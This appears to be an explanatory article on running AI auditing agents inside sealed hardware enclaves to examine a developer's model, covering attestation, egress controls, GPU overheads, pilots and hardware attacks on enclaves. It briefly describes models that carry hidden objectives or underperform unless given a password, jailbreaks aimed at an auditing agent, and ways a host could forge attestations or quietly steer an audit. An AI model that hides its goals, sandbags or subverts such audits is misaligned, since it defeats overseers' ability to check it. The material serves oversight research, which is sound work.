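# AI auditing agents that investigate models inside secure environments

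## What an auditing agent in a sealed environment is, and the problem it answers

An auditing agent is an AI system that examines another AI model, choosing each test based on the results of earlier ones. Several groups have proposed running such an agent inside a sealed computing environment, where it could study a developer's model about as freely as a researcher on the developer's own staff. Only short, checked statements about the model would leave the environment. The idea combines automated auditing with hardware that hides its contents from the people who operate it, two fields that developed separately. It addresses a conflict that has held back outside scrutiny of commercial AI. An overseer (a regulator, a treaty partner or an independent body) learns most from the access that a developer has most reason to refuse.

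In a hypothetical case, a developer owns a language model with one trillion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. An overseer wants to know whether this target model has a hidden objective, a goal it acquired in training and pursues without disclosing it to its users. The developer denies that it does, perhaps sincerely. The developer will tolerate tests but won't let the weights leave its control. At two bytes each, the weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive, and anyone who copied that drive would have the model.

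### What each side needs and what it fears

Black-box access, the least a developer can offer, lets an overseer send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the overseer examine the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. Grey-box access exposes only some of these internals.

The difference matters a good deal when a model has a hidden objective, because the model may give blameless answers to every direct question. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a cruder trick that exploits the same weakness. A developer writes training code that makes the model underperform unless a query contains a particular password, so outside tests make the model look much less capable than it is.

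The method of testing matters as well as the access. A fixed test is a set of questions and a scoring rule written beforehand. In an open-ended investigation, the examiner notices something odd, guesses the cause and designs the next test to check that guess. Nobody can write a good fixed test for a hidden objective without some idea of what the objective is.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, write that an evaluator may need a model's internals, its training data, a version without safeguards (to see the most the model can do), and some proof that the version being tested is the one customers get. Access to a model's internals permits stronger methods and speeds up work that black-box testers already do, such as searching for inputs that make the model misbehave.

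The developer would like to keep nearly everything on that list secret. The weights are expensive to produce. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, on a 2024 estimate. By another estimate they cite, algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a competitor would pay well for details of the developer's methods. A one-page report can reveal a clever change to the architecture, but it cannot contain two terabytes of weights.

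Overseers also need to keep some test questions private. A developer that sees them can train the model to pass, and questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues describe the situation in set notation. *P*_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. *P*_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and *R*_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists when *P*_M ∩ *R*_E or *P*_E ∩ *R*_M is non-empty, and it is mutual when both are. The problem is mutual in the invented case. The overseer requires the weights, which the developer wants to keep private, and the developer wants to see every test that will be run on its weights, including those the overseer wants to keep private.

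*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit, but acknowledges that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, says that providers will not give access to a model's internal computations because they fear exposing trade secrets, and that this impasse has stalled credible oversight.

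### Releasing an answer without the data behind it

Structured transparency means letting an answer out while the data stay in, and the idea has an older literature outside AI auditing. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) splits it into five problems and explains them by comparison with a letter. Input privacy is like the envelope, which stops strangers from reading the contents. Output privacy means leaving sensitive matters out of the letter so that the reader cannot infer them. Input verification is like the signature, and output verification is like the wax seal. Flow governance, which settles who may change the arrangement, is like a safe whose combination only the recipient knows.

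All five apply to the invented case. The overseer must not see the weights (input privacy), and the finding must not let anyone reconstruct how the developer built the model (output privacy). The overseer needs to know that the developer supplied the real model and that the finding came from the agreed examination, and both need a rule about who can change the procedure midway. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), which applies the scheme to AI, warns that privacy alone disadvantages the recipient, who may have no grounds for believing the answer.

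Cryptographers have tools for some of this. In secure multi-party computation, several parties jointly compute a function of their private data and learn only the result. But somebody has to write the function down exactly, and nobody knows how to do that for a question like "does this model have a hidden objective?" Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier of a fact without revealing the data behind it, have a similar problem. Harack and colleagues doubt that these proofs can answer most questions in AI governance, and say that present methods require an enormous amount of computation.

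Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, proposed using a capable machine learning model in place of the trusted intermediary that two parties would once have looked for. The model would work inside what the paper calls a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The abstract sets three conditions: limits on inputs and outputs, explicit control over where information flows, and statelessness, which means that the model keeps nothing from the data it handled. The proposal depends on the large assumption that the model can do the task and can be trusted to do it.

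Their simplest illustration is a classic puzzle in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, a format for the inputs (32-bit integers) and two permitted outputs, "first" and "second". A second illustration is close to an audit. A regulator wants to check that a business does not keep passwords unencrypted, and the business wants to keep its trade secrets private. They agree on a model and a prompt, give the model read access to the code and the database, and let it output only YES or NO.

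This guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one because it rests on judgments about the model and its surroundings rather than on hard mathematical problems. Shumailov and colleagues say this is partly unavoidable, since a question in ordinary language has no exact mathematical form. They also thought the models of early 2025 were not yet good enough. When Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash was given a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 nodes and asked whether a proposed three-colouring was valid, it judged correctly 35% of the time. That result should not weigh much in late 2026, because the model was small and is now old. They also observed that the models wrote correct code for the check more often than they did the check correctly themselves. This observation is still more relevant, because an auditing agent is a language model with tools and the ability to run code.

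An auditing agent fits this design less well, though, because it chooses its questions as it goes, while the password audit uses one question worded in advance. A footnote in the paper allows the model limited authority over which queries to run, provided the parties balance this against transparency, but the paper does not develop the idea. An agent also could not investigate if it forgot each test before the next, so statelessness has to mean that its memory lasts for the whole audit and is erased at the end.

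### Scripts, inspectors and agents

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how rival states could check each other's compliance, compares using an AI as the inspector with using a human or a well-written program.

Hard-coded tests are the easiest for a developer to accept, because the developer can read the program beforehand and confirm that it will output only, say, "pass" or "fail". But whoever writes the program must foresee every way a developer might cheat, which Baker and colleagues call challenging. They still design their detailed protocols around hard-coded tests, on the cautious assumption that human and AI auditors may be unavailable.

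Human auditors can follow a lead, but to do so they must see intermediate results, which they will remember after they leave. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the information that reaches inspectors or, in the extreme, physically isolating volunteers. Harack and colleagues say isolation could range from a ban of some years on working for any state or major AI firm to years of living and working at a site cut off from all networks, though they think the latter would be unworkable in most circumstances. They also question how much a person could find in an object gigabytes to petabytes in size that the person's software had not already found.

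Baker and colleagues write that AI auditors, like human ones, design new tests from intermediate findings, but "unlike humans, their memory can be wiped of confidential information." This is the main argument for using them in a sealed environment. The more thoroughly a human inspector looks, the more secrets they know when they leave. An agent that exists only inside the sealed environment can see any amount of confidential information while reaching its conclusion, and the developer only has to worry about what the conclusion reveals. Baker and colleagues also raise doubts about when agents will be capable and reliable enough, and point to the logistical and cybersecurity problems of deploying them.

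Wiping prevents only leaks through the agent's memory. An unrestricted agent could still reveal a secret in the wording of a finding, and an overseer acting in bad faith could direct it at the wrong target. Harack and colleagues give the example of a state that uses a safety evaluation to learn whether a rival's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so discovers a weakness in the rival's military. Every version of the proposal therefore calls for tight control over what leaves the environment.

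Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a mutually trusted "evaluations bot". They reason that a serious evaluation may need repeated experiments and fine-tuning (further training of the model) with direct access to the weights, which no government will easily grant to another government's employees. Two rival governments might be able to build the bot together. Scher and Thiergart write that such a system "would be very useful" because it would widen the range of mental work that anyone can do on secret material, but that it needs favourable developments in AI. They rated its feasibility as medium and put it one to four years away, or between late 2025 and late 2028 given the report's date of November 2024. The obstacle they single out is that an AI system capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy, and that it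 must also resist jailbreaks, which are adversarial inputs that get a model to disregard its instructions. The target model or its developer would have ample opportunity to supply such inputs.

### One audit from start to finish

Applied to the one-trillion-parameter model, an audit would run as follows.

1. Load. The developer places an encrypted copy of the weights in an enclave, a hardware-isolated computing environment whose contents its operator cannot read. The auditing agent goes in too, along with its tools and any test material the overseer wants to keep secret.
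2. Attest. The hardware signs a report, called an attestation, stating which code it has loaded. Each side compares the report with what it agreed to, and only then releases the keys that decrypt its own material.
3. Investigate. The agent questions the target model, reads its activations, perhaps retrains copies of it, and follows whatever looks suspicious. Nothing it sees at this stage leaves the enclave.
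4. Check outputs. The agent drafts a finding, for instance that the model does have a hidden objective of a certain kind. The draft goes to an egress gate, a checkpoint that holds back anything outside the agreed form.
5. Release. The approved finding goes to the overseer, with a signature that ties it to the attested code.
6. Seal the log. The enclave writes an encrypted, tamper-evident record of everything the agent did, then erases its working memory.
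7. Contest. If the developer disputes the finding, or the overseer distrusts a clean result, agreed conditions determine who may open the log and how much of it.

The last two steps conflict with the feature that made an AI auditor attractive, its ability to forget. An agent that has forgotten everything cannot be questioned about the audit, so the sealed log serves as the record instead. But the log preserves, in encrypted form, much of what the wiping was supposed to destroy.

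### How much of this exists

Sealed environments already exist for running fixed tests on AI models. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. An enclave ran evaluation code that both had approved, and the run took under two hours. The model was GPT-2, which is small and had long been public, and the questions were public too, so the trial tested the procedure without putting anything confidential at risk. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that runs benchmarks in enclaves and publishes signed results, with a prototype on Meta's Llama-3.1. The enclave company Tinfoil (2026) has since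 worked with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on a similar "clean room", where the auditor supplies a dataset and the code to run it, and the laboratory supplies the weights.

Agents that investigate models also exist, though outside any enclave. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that uses chat, data analysis and tools for reading a model's internals. It uncovered a goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and its makers have used it to help audit models as advanced as Claude 4.

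No published work appears to have let an agent investigate a developer's secret weights inside an enclave that controls which findings leave. The nearest attempt seems to be *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), which uses enclave hardware to tie an auditing agent's code to the audit it performs. The agent's language model runs on outside services, though the paper anticipates that providers will eventually offer their frontier models in confidential form. *Auditor in a box* puts an open-source language model inside the enclave, but the model's role is to monitor usage within an agreed scope and repeatedly check a laboratory's internal practices. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes the architecture closest to what the overseer in the invented case would need. It combines confidential hardware, an interface that exposes signals from a model's internals without the raw parameters,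 and controls on what leaves the environment.

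## How a sealed GPU environment runs an audit

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor has to decrypt the data before computing with it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. In the audit of the one-trillion-parameter model, the hardware has to hide each side's secrets from the other side and from whoever owns the computers.

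*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a pilot at Google, describes two ways that owner could cheat. The owner could read the data, or run a program other than the agreed one and send back invented results. Encrypted memory prevents the owner from reading the data, and attestation exposes a switched program.

### From startup to the release of the keys

Most enclaves now used for AI are whole virtual machines, software-defined computers that share one physical machine with others. They run on server processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology. Older enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program and had too little memory for most machine learning.

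Each time an enclave starts, the processor generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops. The host machine's operating system can read only encrypted data, and the processor turns off the debugging tools that would let an operator watch the program run.

Startup also produces the measurement, which is built from cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Each layer of the enclave's software hashes the next layer before handing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Engineers call all this software the trusted computing base, because a flaw in any layer could expose the secrets.

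The processor then signs the result. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation σ as

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(*Code*), *nonce*)

Here sk is a secret key that never leaves the hardware, and the nonce is a random number that the verifier has just chosen. The verifier uses the matching public key, pk, to check that Verify_pk(σ, Hash(*Code*), *nonce*) = 1. Because the nonce is new each time, a dishonest operator can't replay an old attestation from when the machine was running the right code.

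The secret key comes from numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the chips' public keys, so anyone can trace a signature back to Intel or AMD. If the secret numbers leak, the guarantee fails. The attestation report also contains a public key that the enclave created at startup. Only that enclave can decrypt a message encrypted with this key, so an operator can't show the verifier a genuine report from one machine and collect the secrets on another.

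A valid report identifies the software running in an enclave by its hash. To find out what that software does, someone has to compile the published source code and get a bit-for-bit identical program with the same hash. Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that one honest person who rebuilds the program and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. Nobody outside the chip company can do this for the processor's microcode and security firmware, which are closed-source. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't install a doctored version for one victim.

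The enclave receives secret data only at this point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer encrypts the weights beforehand and stores the decryption key in a key management service, a server that uses its keys only under set conditions.

1. The enclave copies in the encrypted weights, which are useless without the key.
2. It sends the key service its attestation report, including its public key.
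3. The service checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
4. The enclave recovers the key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

The overseer can protect its test material the same way, with its own key service. If the developer runs its key service in its account at the cloud company that hosts the enclave, a thief who takes over that account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without using an enclave. The developer can instead run the service on its own machine, but then it has to write the code that checks attestations, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn may be difficult to get right. It can also run the service inside an enclave. According to their paper, a RAND report on protecting model weights effectively requires this for models that must withstand theft by state-sponsored groups.

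### The GPU and the network

Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the weights must move between the two. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how the company's recent GPUs join the enclave. Each GPU has its own fused signing key and produces a hardware report. An NVIDIA service checks this report and the main processor's, and the decryption keys are released only if both pass.

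The GPU can't read the enclave's encrypted memory directly, so the processor encrypts each piece of data a second time and copies it to a shared staging area called the bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it. Results return by the same route. Verma and Drean (2026) note in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that weights and activations are unencrypted once they are in the GPU's own memory. The next section, on hardware attacks, considers whether an attacker with physical access could read them.

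The enclave has no ordinary network connection. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it communicates only through one predefined tunnel to a program on the host, which relays encrypted data it cannot read. The operating system inside has no screen, keyboard or remote login. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain that an administrator who could log in after attestation could change the code, and the signed report would then describe software that was no longer running. In an audit, the egress gate would sit at the enclave's end of the tunnel.

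### Code that the agent writes during the audit

This setup works well for a fixed test, but an auditing agent writes much of its test code after attestation. The measurement can cover the agent's weights, its scaffold and the egress gate, but not the code written later.

The developer could still limit what such programs do. *Attestable Audits*, the 2025 benchmark protocol, runs the audit code and the target model in a sandbox so that neither can interfere with the enclave's own software. Trask, Messing and colleagues add a restriction for code that one party wants to keep secret from the other. The secret parts may call only functions from an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays, and no function on the list can send data out. They designed this to protect trade secrets. It would work equally well for code that an agent has just written and nobody has read, though a short list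 would also limit what the agent could try.

They also speculate that an enclave could catch a model tampering with its own sandbox, since the hash would no longer match the attestation and the machine would halt. This would require the enclave to keep measuring itself during the run. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so it can't detect later changes.

### Many GPUs, and room for the agent

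The H100 GPU in Google's pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the two terabytes of weights in the hypothetical case would fill 25 H100s.

Confidential computing on GPUs began with single chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that extending it to several might not be too difficult, but in 2025 *Attestable Audits* still listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation. Confidential computing now works across the eight GPUs of one server, which exchange partial results over a fast connection called NVLink. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), confidential mode isolates the GPUs as a group but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. The newer Blackwell servers (the B200 and B300) encrypt it.

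A model that needs more than eight GPUs has to run across several servers, and less has been published about this setup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the connections between GPUs out of their analysis. Trask, Messing and colleagues call confidential clusters of many servers the next milestone. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, an account of a 2024 trial, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that a cluster could leak proprietary details through the timing of messages between its GPUs, even if the messages are encrypted.

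The agent also needs memory, though a small one needs little. Duddu and He ran language models of seven to nine billion parameters, supervised by a separate model of eight billion, on a machine with one 94-gigabyte H100. An agent as large as the target model would double the memory the audit needs. If the two don't fit on one server, the agent could run in a second enclave, and each enclave could check the other's attestation before opening an encrypted channel, as a human verifier would. If the agent belongs to a third company that wants to protect its own weights, that company needs a key service too.

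### What the sealing costs

Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at nearly full speed in confidential mode. The slowdown comes from sending data or commands across an encrypted link, which is why published figures range from almost no increase in delay to more than double.

The measurements come from several groups. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) is an early benchmark study, and *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) is from Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory. NVIDIA has tested its own chips. Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting, has published Verma and Drean's benchmarks and McCann-Sayles and Verma's *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026), which reports the test with Pour Demain.

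| Source | Hardware | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* | Hopper | Typical language-model queries | Below 7% for most |
| Hazy Research | H100 | 32-billion-parameter model, long inputs | Just under 1% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | 397-billion-parameter model | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | Text generation, adapted software | As low as about 1% |
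| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | Text generation, unadapted software | About 30% to over 100% more delay per token |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s or H200s | Training | 18–32% lower throughput |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Eight H200s | GLM-5.1, ordinary text generation | 6.7% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Eight H200s | GLM-5.1, reading activations | 33.4% |

The last two rows matter most for an audit because they compare using a model with looking inside it. McCann-Sayles and Verma report an overhead of 33–38% for GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. However, their breakdown gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1, and the 38.3% comes from timings for which they name no model. They credit the measurements to Pour Demain's technical brief.

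The slowdown comes from the way the software reads activations. To generate one token (a word or part of a word), the GPU performs hundreds of operations, each launched by the main processor. vLLM, the program that ran the model, normally avoids these separate launches by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it with a single command per token. The test used vllm-lens, a library from the UK AI Security Institute. It relies on hooks, small pieces of Python that copy out the activations as each layer runs. Replaying the recording would skip the hooks, so vllm-lens turns recording off and the processor launches each operation separately. Verma and Drean found that a launch on a B300 took 7.4 microseconds with confidential mode off and 26 microseconds with it on.

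On the unnamed model, a run took 0.445 seconds with recording on and no enclave. Turning recording off, still without an enclave, raised this to 1.589 seconds. Adding both confidential mode and the hooks raised it to 2.168 seconds. Reading activations in the enclave took almost five times as long as ordinary use outside it, but most of the extra time came from the interpretability software, which would also slow an audit on an unprotected machine. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest launching operations individually only in the layers under study, but leave this to future work.

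The largest overhead in the table, over 100%, occurs when a server handles few requests at once, because the GPU then has little arithmetic over which to spread the fixed delays. An agent that asks a question, reads the answer and then decides what to ask next creates this kind of workload, unless it pursues many leads in parallel. Better software can greatly reduce the overhead. On an unprotected GPU, vLLM saves about 3 milliseconds per step by preparing each step while the results of the previous one are still being copied. Phala, another confidential computing company, found that the same technique adds about 4 milliseconds per step in confidential mode, because the copies no longer overlap with other work. NVIDIA's adapted software avoids some of these delays, which accounts for much of the gap between Verma and Drean's 1% and their 30%.

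An agent might also retrain copies of the target model. Full retraining lost 18–21% of its speed in Verma and Drean's tests, while LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, lost 30–32%. They ran each training test only once per mode, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Loading two terabytes of weights through a single link would take a little over two minutes at the 15 gigabytes per second they measured for ordinary transfers to a B300. An audit has no customers waiting for a reply, so a slowdown of a third, or even a half, is acceptable if the sealed environment persuades a developer to allow access it would otherwise refuse.

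### What has been run

The 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined ran on a Microsoft Azure machine with an H100. The institute's dataset was a five-row sample. Each side first saw a fabricated version of the other's material, so that a researcher could write the test without access to the real material. Both sides then approved the code. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that, with everyone on one call, writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of machine time. The researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, and a company would not accept that for an unreleased model.

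*Attestable Audits* ran its prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which offered only CPUs, so Llama-3.1-8B had to be compressed to four bits per weight. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for an uncompressed copy on an unprotected GPU. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the GPU copy. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure matches their price for a CPU without an enclave. Their price with the enclave is $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. Measurements on confidential GPUs have since made these cost figures obsolete.

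The protocol is more relevant today than the prototype. The enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the audit code, the dataset and the result, and publishes it in a public log. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash against the log before answering, so the customer knows they are using the model that passed the audit.

In August 2026, a trial put real secrets from both sides at risk for the first time. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are proprietary, with questions that Google could not see. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The Singapore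 AI Safety Institute used its own prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context. The enclave had one H100 and ran on Google Cloud, and OpenMined's software handled the approvals.

AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers, so the enclave apparently released full responses to the evaluator rather than a short verdict. This is harmless for a chat model whose answers any customer can see, but releasing a description of the model's internals would be a serious leak.

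Trask, Messing and colleagues describe three limitations of the trial. Flash-Lite depends on proprietary code that the team could not replace with open-source equivalents in the time available, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Because Google was the developer, the owner of the computers and the verifier, an overseer who distrusted it would have gained much less from the attestation than they might expect from cryptographic evidence.

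Part of this problem already has a fix. Two months before the trial, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of the same Google service could have Intel verify the attestation instead. An overseer could also insist on a cloud company unconnected with the developer. Neither step would have made the proprietary code readable.

In all three exercises, the parties agreed on the tests beforehand. Trask, Messing and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, rather than hardware speed. With an auditing agent, the parties would review one agent and one set of limits in advance instead of approving each new test, but they would need much more confidence in those limits.

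### Designs closer to an open investigation

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), on evaluations of general-purpose AI, describes on-site evaluation at the developer's premises as "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". Several designs try to give remote investigators comparable access.

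The interface that *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes, called the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, is a standard set of requests that an evaluator can make of a model. Pour Demain's proposed test harness, as McCann-Sayles and Verma describe it, shows what such requests might include:

- recording activations;
- steering the model by altering its internal representations;
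- tracing which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle an input;
- computing gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

An agent behind such an interface could request a middle layer's activations on a suspicious prompt, compare them with those on an innocent one, and use the difference to choose its next request. It would never hold the weights, so it would have less to leak if it went wrong or the target model manipulated it. But it could make only the requests that the interface's designers provided for, so they would have to foresee some of what an audit needs, as the designers of fixed tests must. A general request such as "record this layer" still leaves the agent far more freedom than a list of questions.

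The same paper describes three deployment topologies that distribute trust differently among the parties, in the hope that each developer will find one it can accept. It judges the underlying confidential hardware ready for production. The interface still needs to be built and tested, and the paper recommends a pilot facility of limited scope.

Existing schemes each build their own protocol from scratch, so adding a new party or a new kind of secret means establishing the chain of trust again. *Cove* provides reusable attested computations that the parties can combine into an audit of several stages. This would suit an audit in which the target model, the agent and the test material have three different owners. Cove has an open-source version for Intel TDX and has been demonstrated on a confidential benchmark, which is again a fixed test.

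Duddu and He's Trusted Model Environment puts a language model to work inside the enclave. It builds on the proposal by Shumailov and colleagues to let a capable model take the place of a trusted intermediary, and it adds a way to prove what the model did. One attestation covers the hash of the model's weights and another covers the hash of each private input. A further one, for each answer, ties the answer to the instructions, the inputs and the model that produced it:

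σ_inf = Sign_sk(Hash(π, σ_in, σ_M, *output*), *nonce*)

Here π is the instruction given to the model, σ_in is the attestation of the input and σ_M is the attestation of the model. Since each signature contains the earlier ones, nobody can swap an input or an answer afterwards without breaking the chain of signatures.

Getting a hardware signature at every step would be slow, so the enclave creates a signing key in its own memory, has the hardware attest to that key once, and signs everything else with it. An auditing agent that takes hundreds of steps could document each one quickly this way. Longer answers also take longer to generate, so an outside observer could learn a little from the delay. To prevent this, the model always generates a fixed number of tokens and the software discards the padding.

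Duddu and He tested the system on reading comprehension, on finding the categories that several private collections share, and on answering questions from a private database. In each task, the parties supply the question and the model answers it. Duddu and He did not test a model that chooses its own next question, or one that examines another model.

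## What can break the sealed environment

Security researchers have defeated both the memory encryption and the attestation of enclaves, on hardware that was on sale at the time. How much this matters to an audit depends on who has the opportunity to attack. An attack that needs an hour of unsupervised physical access to the server is a much bigger worry when the developer under audit owns the building than when the server is in a third company's data centre.

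### Gaps in the measurement

Some failures require no attack on the hardware, only something that the measurement leaves out. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built a system that runs AI on users' messages inside enclaves so that not even Meta can read them. A security firm examined it before launch, and Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.)

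The system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to load code that logged every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have matched. The fingerprint also left out the tables that describe the machine's devices to the enclave's operating system, so a hostile host could have announced a fake device and gained access to protected memory. WhatsApp's software accepted whatever version number the firmware reported, so a compromised old version could have reported a false one. And because the attestation reports contained no fresh random number, an attacker who had broken into one enclave could have kept presenting its old report indefinitely.

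Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why in writing. Trail of Bits attributes the issues to the implementation rather than the idea of an enclave, but expects other deployments to repeat the same mistakes.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks gaps of this kind may be the most likely way for such a system to fail. They let an adversary undermine the attestation without breaking any cryptography. An auditing agent would probably make them more common because it has so many settings, such as its prompt, the tools it may use, how long it may run, and what the egress gate accepts. If the fingerprint covered the agent's weights and code but not its prompt, a developer hosting the audit could add a line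 telling the agent to leave one topic alone. But anyone who reads the code and configuration carefully before the audit starts can spot these mistakes.

### Whoever holds the machine

The operator of a computer controls its host software, and that control has sometimes been enough to break the sealed environment. Tom's Hardware describes an attack called Fabricked, from a paper for the USENIX Security 2026 conference, that gave a malicious host full access to the memory of AMD enclaves and could forge their attestation reports. The researchers reported a 100% success rate, with no physical access and no code running inside the enclave. A host can also learn about a program indirectly, through side channels such as its pattern of memory use. In *SNPeek*, a response to one toolkit for measuring such leaks, AMD classes them as known behaviour outside what it promises its enclaves will prevent,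 though it points to new features in its Zen 5 processors.

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 require physical access to the server, because the attacker has to put a small circuit board between the processor and its memory modules. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads the memory traffic (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, alters it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extends the WireTap approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but The Hacker News (2025) gives about $1,000 for WireTap and less than $50 for Battering RAM.

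| Attack | What it defeated | Cost of equipment | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, including the key that signs attestations | About $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Under €50 | Intel and AMD: out of scope; Intel suggests an integrity mode on newer chips |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's GPU attestation when it depends on them | Under $1,000 | Intel: position unchanged; AMD: no fix planned |

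"Out of scope" means that the vendor never promised to resist this kind of attack. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and cites a 2021 paper that said so. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps to that position while acknowledging that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix on the same grounds. This position is reasonable for a cloud customer whose host guards its buildings and has a reputation to protect, but it leaves an overseer with no protection against physical attacks by a developer that hosts its own audit.

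TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for AI because it works against TDX and the newest version of SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign a genuine-looking report for any software on any computer. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different machine as their own, which let them run GPU workloads with no enclave. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security review of NVIDIA's system, explains that the system inherits the security assumptions of the processor's enclave and adds new places to attack.

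A developer that extracted a chip's attestation key could show the overseer a forged attestation that passes verification and never run the agreed audit. It could also read the overseer's secret test questions and write the finding itself. The key could come from any chip in good standing, so the developer would not have to touch the server named for the audit. An outsider with a stolen key could pose as an enclave and ask the developer's key service for the key that decrypts the weights.

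The memory encryption in server enclaves is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same location always produces the same encrypted text, which leaks information. The designers accepted this weakness when they raised protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Software updates can't repair it, and Intel has told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors with an update. KU Leuven adds that Battering RAM leaves no trace, and that attackers might reach the motherboard through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance.

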